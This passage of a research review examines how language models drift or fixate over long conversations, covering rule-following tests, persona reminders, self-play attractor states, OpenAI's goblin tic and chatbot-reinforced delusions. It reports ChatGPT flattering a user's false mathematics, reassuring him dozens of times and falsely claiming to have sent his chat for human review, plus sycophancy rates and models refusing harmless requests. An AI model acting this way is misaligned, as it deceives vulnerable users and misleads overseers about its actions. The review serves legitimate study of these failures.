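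The results also depend on the model. Llama 3.3 70B showed no meaningful drift after coding in either study. But Qwen 3 32B showed the effect in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions, so the choice of models can't fully explain the results. The models in the 23-model comparison were reading a session written by Claude, and some may have been imitating its style. Most of these models haven't been tested for drift caused by their own coding history.

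### Forgetting a rule or breaking it

Some recent models follow explicit instructions well. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave each of seven models one rule to follow throughout a conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user then asked related questions without repeating the rule. Some of these questions invited long answers, which made the rule harder to follow. A reply counted as a success only if it followed the rule and answered the question.

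The table shows the percentage of successes at turns 3 and 12, and the number of failures among 125 tests at five points in the conversation.

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Rule still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 92 | 96 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92 | 96 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
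| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 92 | 88 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 64 | 54 | 47 | 43 |

Five of the seven models stayed above 90 percent at every point, and three did slightly better at turn 12 than at turn 3. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell to 54 percent, but it was already failing more than a third of the time at turn 3, so the length of the conversation can't explain most of its failures.

The last column comes from a second test. After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model to state the rule in a copy of the same conversation. Models could usually still recall the rule they had broken, stating it in 70 of 79 cases (88.6 percent), or 84.4 percent of cases when Gemini is excluded.

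In a follow-up, the other six models complied with number, format and logic rules 94.4 percent of the time at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could recall the number rules every time but followed them only 79.2 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the reply. These look more like mistakes in carrying out the rule than signs of forgetting it. The assistant in the dinner example might likewise be able to repeat the three-sentence limit while writing five paragraphs.

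### When and how to remind a model

Restating a rule often helps, but not always. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, Gemini fully recovered in 53.2 percent of cases, and the other models that had failed did so in 66.7 to 100 percent. Reminders also need to be up to date. When the user had changed a rule but the software kept restating the old version, the models followed the old rule in 74.3 percent of cases. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero.

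*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reminding a model to stay in character. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

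The scores started at about 27. Without reminders, they fell to 7.6, so the student had lost most of the visible symptoms by the end. The table shows the final scores and how much each method slowed the decline after reminders could first take effect.

| Reminder | When given | Final score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
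| The same two sentences | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the specific behaviour that had changed | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating a fixed reminder only after the models drifted had no clear advantage over repeating it on a schedule. It also took more reminders, because they drifted often. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. In the most successful method, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction to correct the difference, such as to show more restlessness. This method still lost some points, mostly before the first reminder could take effect.

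The 87 percent figure probably overstates how well the character was preserved. The instructions addressed the same 18 symptoms the judges rated, so the model could raise its score without becoming a more convincing student. The researchers tested this method only with drift detection and can't separate the effect of the specific advice from that of the extra model and the recent conversation it read.

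These students changed much more than the models in Zhu and Yuan's tests, perhaps because a character is harder to maintain than a rule. The three-bullet rule applies to every answer, whereas a student can show restlessness only when the conversation allows it. Some of the decline could also occur because the judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described losing their homework may have less reason to mention it again.

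### Can one account explain drift and stickiness?

The dinner example suggested a simple explanation, that each new message shifts attention from the original instructions to recent text. This fits the conversations in which Llama stopped following its own instructions and adopted the other chatbot's. It also fits Xiang's experiment and the growing attention that Wan and colleagues' agents gave to their own replies.

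Dilution doesn't explain several of the results. The filler text in Ding and colleagues' control was as long as the real session and would have diluted earlier instructions just as much, yet models drifted more after the real session. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. The kind of text a model has been reading evidently matters as well as the amount. Lu and colleagues' conversations had no system prompt to dilute, and a request for practical help could bring the default persona back even though the context had grown longer. And a model that can repeat a rule while breaking it hasn't lost access to the rule, although the rule may have too little influence on what it writes.

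Ding and colleagues' result on compaction provides little evidence about dilution, because they mostly measured drift using a stretch of fixed length from each session. It might otherwise be another objection, since compaction shortens the history and should restore the instructions' share of the context.

A habit seems to last when each reply adds another example of it to the conversation. If a model is told to write in French, each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French. The same process can preserve a mistake, as in the running-total experiment, where earlier wrong answers led to more wrong ones. An instruction to keep replies short would last while the replies stay short, but after one long recipe, later replies may follow the recipe's length instead. Drift and persistence could therefore both come from the model continuing the pattern in its context.

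The context alone doesn't determine how a model reacts to a new kind of message. Post-training also affects the reaction, by giving the model a default persona and some tendency to leave it when a user is distressed or asks about the model's inner life. These tendencies differ between models, which would explain why the same coding session changed Haiku's manner but not Opus 4.1's.

Researchers could test the renewal account by keeping the instruction and conversation length the same while editing the model's earlier replies to follow or break the instruction. Leins and colleagues' results offer a partial test. Their software deleted each reminder after one reply but left that reply in the conversation. The symptom score still fell by about five points on average during intervals without a new reminder, although that average includes the early decline before any reminders. These results suggest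 that renewal is weak when it happens only occasionally, since one reply in character was apparently not enough to keep the student in character.

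## Where do recurring themes come from when nobody raised them?

Two copies of Claude Opus 4, connected to each other and told to do as they liked, almost always ended up discussing consciousness, though nobody had brought it up. A few months later, OpenAI's models began comparing things to goblins, also without anyone mentioning them first.

Both themes come mainly from training. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward that favoured them. Researchers don't yet know what in Claude's training started the spiritual theme, which usually appears only in long conversations where nobody changes the subject. Fixations that look similar have come from an edited system prompt and from a change researchers made inside a network.

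### What two copies of Claude talk about

Anthropic reported the first theme in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes its tests of the model. The researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other (self-play), with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

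In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, "eternal" 54 times and "love" 53 times. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a set of behaviours that conversations settle into regardless of their starting topic. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

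When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. That stage also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role. In one test, Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. An open invitation therefore makes the theme much more common, but the theme can appear without one.

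Later Claude models tend towards different topics and endings. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations, each 30 turns long and between copies of the same model, for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Spiritual bliss, which the card describes as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, ended 32 percent of Opus 4.1's conversations and none from the 4.5 generation onwards. In 57 percent of Opus 4.6's conversations, the copies ended by exchanging single emoji.

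When copies of Mythos Preview talked to each other, they got stuck saying goodbye. In 55 percent of these conversations, they ended up discussing why they couldn't finish, coherently but repetitively. The model also tends to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, so self-play may exaggerate an existing habit.

### Does every model have its own theme?

Other developers' models have their own recurring themes. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, by a researcher in the MATS training programme, describes 30-turn conversations in which many models talked to copies of themselves, using five open prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures. When prompted to talk about climbing, its copies moved from climbing styles to a method for translating difficulty grades between gyms, then repeated a line about grades being local.

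One reader objected that prompts such as "Explore freely" sound vaguely hippie-ish and might suggest a spiritual theme, and proposed more clinical wording. Replying below the post, the author pointed to the climbing test and said that prompts probably have some influence, but not a lot. GPT-5.2's results support this. It responded to the same prompts by designing procedures, so the wording alone can't explain why another model turns to spirituality.

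The author also gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt that forbade frameworks, decision trees and versions of a plan. By turn 22, it was offering a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task. When the prompt kept the ban but also told it to talk about climbing, it stayed on climbing in three runs, though in very technical detail. The concrete subject seems to have suppressed the theme better than the ban did, but a few runs are not enough to establish this.

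In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this more systematically by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A program converted each message into 384 numbers, so that similar messages had similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic, so the remaining differences mostly reflected the model and its style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started in about the same region whichever model it was, but gradually moved to a region that differed by model.

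To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score. They took the average squared distance from a model's final messages to those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. They count any score above 1 as separation, and eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08.

That threshold is too low, because the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. If both groups have a spread of 4 and the same centre, the average is 8 and the score is 2, although the groups overlap completely. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so their scores are not evidence of a separate region.

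The two controls are more convincing. In the first, Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant", and the conversations still separated by model, so the debating roles didn't create the pattern. In the second, they repeated some debates with three random seeds, which change the sampler's random choices, and the debates ended in similar regions.

### When different models meet

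Ko and Geiping also paired different models. For each pair, they measured how far a model moved along the line from its usual endpoint in self-play to its partner's. A pull of 0 means that the model ended at its own usual endpoint, and 1 means that it ended at its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67.

Some of this pull could be chance. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from its partner's region, its next debate would probably end closer, whoever the partner was, and this would count as pull. A second set of self-play debates, scored the same way, would show how much pull to expect without another model's influence. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner, typically by about 0.8 of the line's length, so pairing two models doesn't simply produce a blend of them.

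The models' behaviour gives clearer evidence of influence. Another model scored each message from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery and commenting on the conversation itself. Haiku averaged 0.33 for such comments in self-play, and the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.12. Haiku's partners also made more of these comments with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Anthropic found the same habit in separate tests, where half of Haiku 4.5's self-play conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

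The input can supply a theme too. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) found five groups of end states in DeepSeek V3, one of them sensual. About a fifth of the conversations fed to the model bordered on pornography, which probably explains that group. But Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no such group under the same procedure, perhaps because it has stricter limits on explicit content.

### Which models reach spiritual bliss?

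The spiritual theme also appears in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message self-play conversations with each of seven models. They told both copies in a prompt that they were AI agents talking to another AI agent, with complete freedom to explore whatever "calls to you". A judge model assigned each conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, as spiritual bliss.

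Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. For example, two copies of Grok followed an invented lawsuit over many messages, while two copies of GPT-4.1 nano moved from a myth to advice on turning it into a PDF.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, probably because the two groups defined bliss differently. Anthropic looked for capitals and celebratory emoji, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 conversation that Lopez-Sola and colleagues print ends with short lines about gratitude and peaceful silence. Their prompt was also more suggestive than Anthropic's, which only told the models that they could act freely.

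Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether these conversations made the models less safe. They left each finished conversation in the context and sent the model harmful requests, mostly about science and medicine. The share of safe replies rose in all five models that had room to improve. The rise was large in Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest in Grok and marginal in GPT-4.1 nano. Lu and colleagues had linked distance from the default assistant persona to more harmful answers, so a long mystical conversation might have been expected to lower the share of safe replies.

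The largest drops in harmful replies followed conversations that reached bliss, but the spiritual content may have had little to do with them. Most of those conversations came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the conversations that didn't reach bliss came from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the comparison is mostly between different models. In DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful replies. Grok's improvement could partly be general caution, because it refused about six times as many harmless requests after a conversation. Gemini and DeepSeek showed no such increase.

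### Repetition without a theme

Models can converge without settling on any particular subject. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* paired Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, neither of which had been post-trained. The conversations started from 50 sentences taken from novels, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o. Within 25 turns, 35 of the conversations had become repetitive. In one, a sentence about train stations at night led to a long list of local shops the writer likes to visit.

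The setup made repetition more likely than in a chat because replies were limited to 50 tokens and each model read only the other's latest message. Once one model had written a repetitive message, the other had nothing else to continue from. The result shows that two separately trained models can lock each other into a loop, but 35 in 50 is not a reliable estimate of how often chat assistants do this.

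The post on attractor states suggests that long self-play may erode the assistant training and return models to this earlier behaviour. It tests this by running the same conversations with versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. Versions from the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example dialogues, mostly repeated empty assistant phrases word for word. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they wrote tutorials and fantasy stories. At one point during the later reinforcement learning stage, four of five conversations consisted of short, meditative messages about being together and waiting.

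The meditative style became more common late in post-training, which suggests that post-training supplies at least some of the themes. This increase doesn't fit a simple return to pre-assistant behaviour. But with only five conversations per version, chance could account for some of the differences, and the finished OLMo models had no consistent theme.

### Can small biases add up?

Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, proposes that self-play amplifies a bias too small to notice in one reply. He compares this to an experiment in which people had ChatGPT repeatedly reproduce an image, each time from the previous copy. After many rounds, the people in the picture had become grotesque caricatures of black people. Alexander suggests that a slight tendency to add diversity built up with each copy. On this view, Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious,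 which gave it a slightly hippie-like character, and two instances of Claude reinforce this character in each other.

A simple calculation shows what this explanation requires. Let *x*ₙ be the amount of spiritual content in message *n*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *a* × *x*ₙ + *b*.

Here *b* is the bias, the amount a model adds unprompted, and *a* is how strongly it reflects what the other copy just wrote. In this example, *b* is 0.01 and the content starts at zero. If *a* is 0.9, each reply tones down the previous one, and the content levels off at *b*/(1 − *a*), or 0.1. If *a* is 1.1, each reply slightly exaggerates the previous one, and the content reaches 0.16 after ten messages, 0.57 after 20, and the maximum at message 26.

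The same tiny bias can therefore leave a theme faint or let it take over the conversation, depending on whether *a* is above 1. This could explain why people rarely see the state in ordinary use. Suppose a human partner picks up only half of the spiritual content the model writes. The effective value of *a* from one model reply to the next is then 0.55 instead of 1.1, and the content levels off at about 0.02.

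Some of the evidence is consistent with themes building up gradually over a conversation. Conversations that ended after seven turns usually stopped before the spiritual stage. Escalation also occurs with other subjects. In an example from the attractor-state post, one copy of Grok played a user, and the conversation began with help on a spreadsheet and ended in capitalised excitement about fantasy football and video games.

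Other evidence counts against amplification as a full explanation. In the examples Anthropic printed, Claude Opus 4 asks about the other copy's consciousness or experience in its first message. The bias is therefore already large when the model meets another AI, and amplification is only needed to explain the later move into gratitude and symbols. Ko and Geiping's models also didn't move to extreme opinions. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate its agreement with the statement under debate from 1 to 5. When the models weren't assigned sides, their ratings settled at different levels and stayed there, which is what the calculation gives when *a* is below 1.

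Researchers could measure *a* directly by writing messages with different amounts of spiritual content, giving each to a model as the other copy's latest message, and checking whether the reply contains more or less. If amplification is the cause, replies should contain more than the message did until the content is close to its maximum. Replacing some messages midway with neutral ones should also set the process back by a predictable number of turns. Nobody has yet published such a test.

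### Goblins in ChatGPT

Some habits appear in single replies, without any build-up. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. A word may be common because it is useful, so the review recommends comparing its frequency with that in similar writing and asking whether it makes a necessary distinction. By this standard, calling a sticky risotto a "little goblin" might be a tic, while mentioning goblins in a fantasy story is not.

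OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced such a tic. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd mentions of creatures asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

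With GPT-5.4, the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all replies but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per reply as the rest of ChatGPT did. Its system prompt included instructions to use playful language and described the world as strange, but the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

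OpenAI then looked at the rewards it had used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

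The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why goblins appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by almost the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the prompt. The model had evidently learned a general tendency to mention creatures, not one confined to the Nerdy personality.

Training then reinforced the habit, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training. Answers that mentioned goblins could become examples, which made the model more likely to mention goblins in new answers, and some of those could be reused too. This resembles the self-play calculation, but the theme builds up over rounds of training rather than messages. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, along with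 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

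This is unusually good evidence about where a habit came from, because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the training data and the usage records. However, OpenAI doesn't report running the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the creature-friendly reward and compare the results. Its evidence for the reuse of answers is weaker than its evidence for the reward, because finding goblins in the training examples shows that the loop was possible but not how much it added to the habit.

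### A bridge and a conspiracy theory

In May 2024, Anthropic deliberately made a model fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning a pattern in the model's activations, that became active when text or images concerned the bridge. They strengthened this feature without retraining the model or telling it to talk about the bridge, then briefly let the public talk to the result, called Golden Gate Claude. It brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

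In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. This is a conspiracy theory that white people there are the targets of an organised extermination campaign. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

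Either case could have looked like a habit learned in training to someone who read only the replies. Grok's fixation started suddenly and ended once xAI restored the prompt, which would be very surprising if the habit were stored in the weights, the numbers set during training. The goblins spread over several model releases and kept appearing after the prompt that had encouraged them was removed.

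### How to find the source

Most of these cases can be distinguished by starting a new conversation with the same system prompt and by repeating the original conversation without it.

| Source of the theme | In a new conversation | Without the system prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Disappears | Remains | The lemon tart |
| System prompt | Returns | Disappears | Grok and "white genocide" |
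| Weights | Returns | Remains | Goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| Amplified feature | Returns | Remains | Golden Gate Claude |

Before the first check, the tester should switch off any memory feature. For the second check, the tester also has to remove the model's earlier replies on the theme, because they may keep it going even if the system prompt started it.

The two checks can't distinguish a learned habit from an amplified feature. A developer can tell them apart by switching the amplification off, but an outsider without access to the network can't. Outsiders often can't remove a consumer product's system prompt either, although many developers also offer their models through a programming interface, where users can supply their own system prompt.

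Many themes have more than one source, so testers need to compare how often a theme appears, not just whether it does. The Nerdy prompt made goblins far more common, but the weights produced some without it. The spiritual state depends on the weights, since different models given the same open prompts settle on different themes, and also on the conversation, since they usually do so only after many messages.

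Detecting rare habits also requires large samples. If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of a thousand, a tester who reads ten replies will see none 99 percent of the time. The tester would need to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and many more to tell whether removing a prompt has halved the rate. OpenAI could detect the rise after GPT-5.1 because it could count words across ChatGPT's traffic, while a single user would have noticed only an occasional odd metaphor.

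## How can fixation mislead a user, and how can a user exploit it?

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. Unlike the goblin theme, this one started with a loose idea from Brooks, which ChatGPT then enlarged.

Researchers have since collected chat logs from people with similar experiences and replayed them to newer models. Some of these models endorse delusions much less often, but a long history still makes certain harmful replies more common. The reason is harder to identify because a model that persists in a theme, a model that agrees with whatever the user now writes, and a user who keeps returning to an idea can all produce the same transcript.

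### How a question about pi grew

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the New York Times investigation of the case. The conversation began when Brooks asked for a simple explanation of pi. It moved on to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It then called a vague idea of his about time and numbers "revolutionary", named the idea, and suggested uses for it in logistics and cryptography.

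ChatGPT then claimed to have cracked standard encryption with the new mathematics, although the real programs it wrote had made little progress. This claim turned a business idea into an apparent security emergency. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and to security professionals. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT interpreted this evidence against the theory as a sign of how serious the findings were.

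Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words in this conversation and Brooks about 90,000, so most of the text it had to build on was its own.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that the discovery was false. But when he asked it to report to OpenAI what had happened, it claimed to have sent the conversation for human review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission, confirmed with the company that ChatGPT had no way to do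 this (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on the conversation. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being, and published them two months before Brooks asked about pi. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent for affirming that the user was unique, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Zeff notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety system. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside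 the rates for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot may agree with most people most of the time.

### What one case can show

The transcript shows that a widely used chatbot could endorse a false theory for three weeks while the user repeatedly asked whether it was real. We can't learn from it what Brooks would have believed without the chatbot. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular "AI psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the illness.

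One case also doesn't show how common the problem is. According to an article from Santa Clara University, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week, but the figure includes people whose symptoms are unrelated to the chatbot.

The New York Times reporters also tested whether other chatbots would have done better. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. The article concludes that Gemini had recognised the delusion when Brooks consulted it because it had not been part of the earlier conversation. That is plausible, but Brooks had asked Gemini to assess a claim, whereas the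 reporters had it continue a friendly conversation. A better comparison would ask the same question at the end of the long history and in a new chat.

The case contains some evidence for both persistence and agreement. ChatGPT stood by the mathematics when Brooks expressed doubt, which looks like persistence. But people who ask whether they sound crazy usually hope to hear that they don't, so a model that tells users what they want to hear would have given the same answer. Once Brooks was angry and certain, ChatGPT abandoned the theory and invented the report he was demanding, which fits agreement better than persistence. Brooks changed his mind when he got an independent opinion, so his own persistence can't be the whole explanation.

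Another user, Michael Lines, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over exchanges that he says drove him into a religious mania. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that, in his logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he wrote that he worried he was being delusional. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that Brooks is also suing OpenAI.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

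*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and on a test sample its labels matched the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent.

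Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the model expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The researchers point out that such messages could encourage heavy use or result from it. The sample consists of people who had been harmed, so these figures don't describe ordinary users.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to estimate who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades exponentially. They measured the influence in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before the effect falls by half.

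| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot at first, but the effect soon fades. After two more turns by the chatbot, the user's message adds only about 0.28 to the log-odds of another delusional reply, while a delusional message from the chatbot itself still adds about 0.73. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds.

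These estimates support all three explanations to some extent. Chatbots quickly agree with a user's delusion, then keep it going themselves, and users persist in it for about as long. The chatbots also seem to influence the users. When Mehta and colleagues removed this influence from their statistical model, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

But the method, known as Granger causality, tests only whether earlier messages help to predict later ones. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could produce the same pattern. The subject of the conversation is an obvious candidate. In an hour-long conversation about faster-than-light travel, the user and the chatbot may both write many delusional messages, even if no message influences the next. Similar questions in a row created the same problem in the studies of refusal. The labelling may also contribute to the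 pattern, because the language model that judged each message saw the three before it, so a delusional message could have affected the labels of those that followed.

### When the user's messages stay the same

Tests with a fixed script rule out one of the three explanations, because the simulated user persists in the same way whatever the model replies. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in late 2025, one for each day of a simulated month. The user first mentioned stress and asked about privacy, then gradually came to believe that technology was being used to target him. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of mental illness. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

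| Model | First day it raised mental illness | Days it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

Since every model received the same messages, the differences must come from the models or from chance. Each model had only one conversation, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

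The four models that never raised mental illness gave fewer factual explanations and more emotional support as the month went on. Sterna and colleagues describe this as deepening engagement without recognition. The replies kept adapting to a user who was getting worse, so this isn't perseveration in the simple sense of repeating a response.

Recognising a problem early can have drawbacks too. By day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 was already advising the user to stop talking to it, though he had reported only trouble sleeping and a feeling that his devices were watching him. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature because it leaves little opportunity to help someone examine the belief.

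*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories instead of a script. It took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 users' logs and had newer models reply to each user message. Each test used the original transcript without the model's earlier replies, so those replies couldn't improve or worsen the rest of the conversation.

GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6 percent of its replies, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o and 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original chatbots did so in 86.2 percent of their replies, which isn't a fair baseline because the researchers chose excerpts that contained harmful replies. As a result, even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered again.

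Lower sycophancy didn't guarantee a safer model. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic, at 9.9 percent, but it discouraged harm in only 5 percent of the replies tested for this. GPT-5.4 was about twice as sycophantic but discouraged harm in 63 percent.

### Does agreement grow with the conversation?

Moore and colleagues also added more of the preceding conversation to the *DelusionEval* excerpts. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. The researchers then estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of how often earlier replies had already shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of a personal bond by about 6. Length had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

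In these tests, longer conversations made models more likely to join in the delusion but not measurably more flattering, which counts against the idea that long conversations are risky mainly because models become more agreeable. However, the histories came mostly from GPT-4o, and a model may respond differently to a long history it wrote itself.

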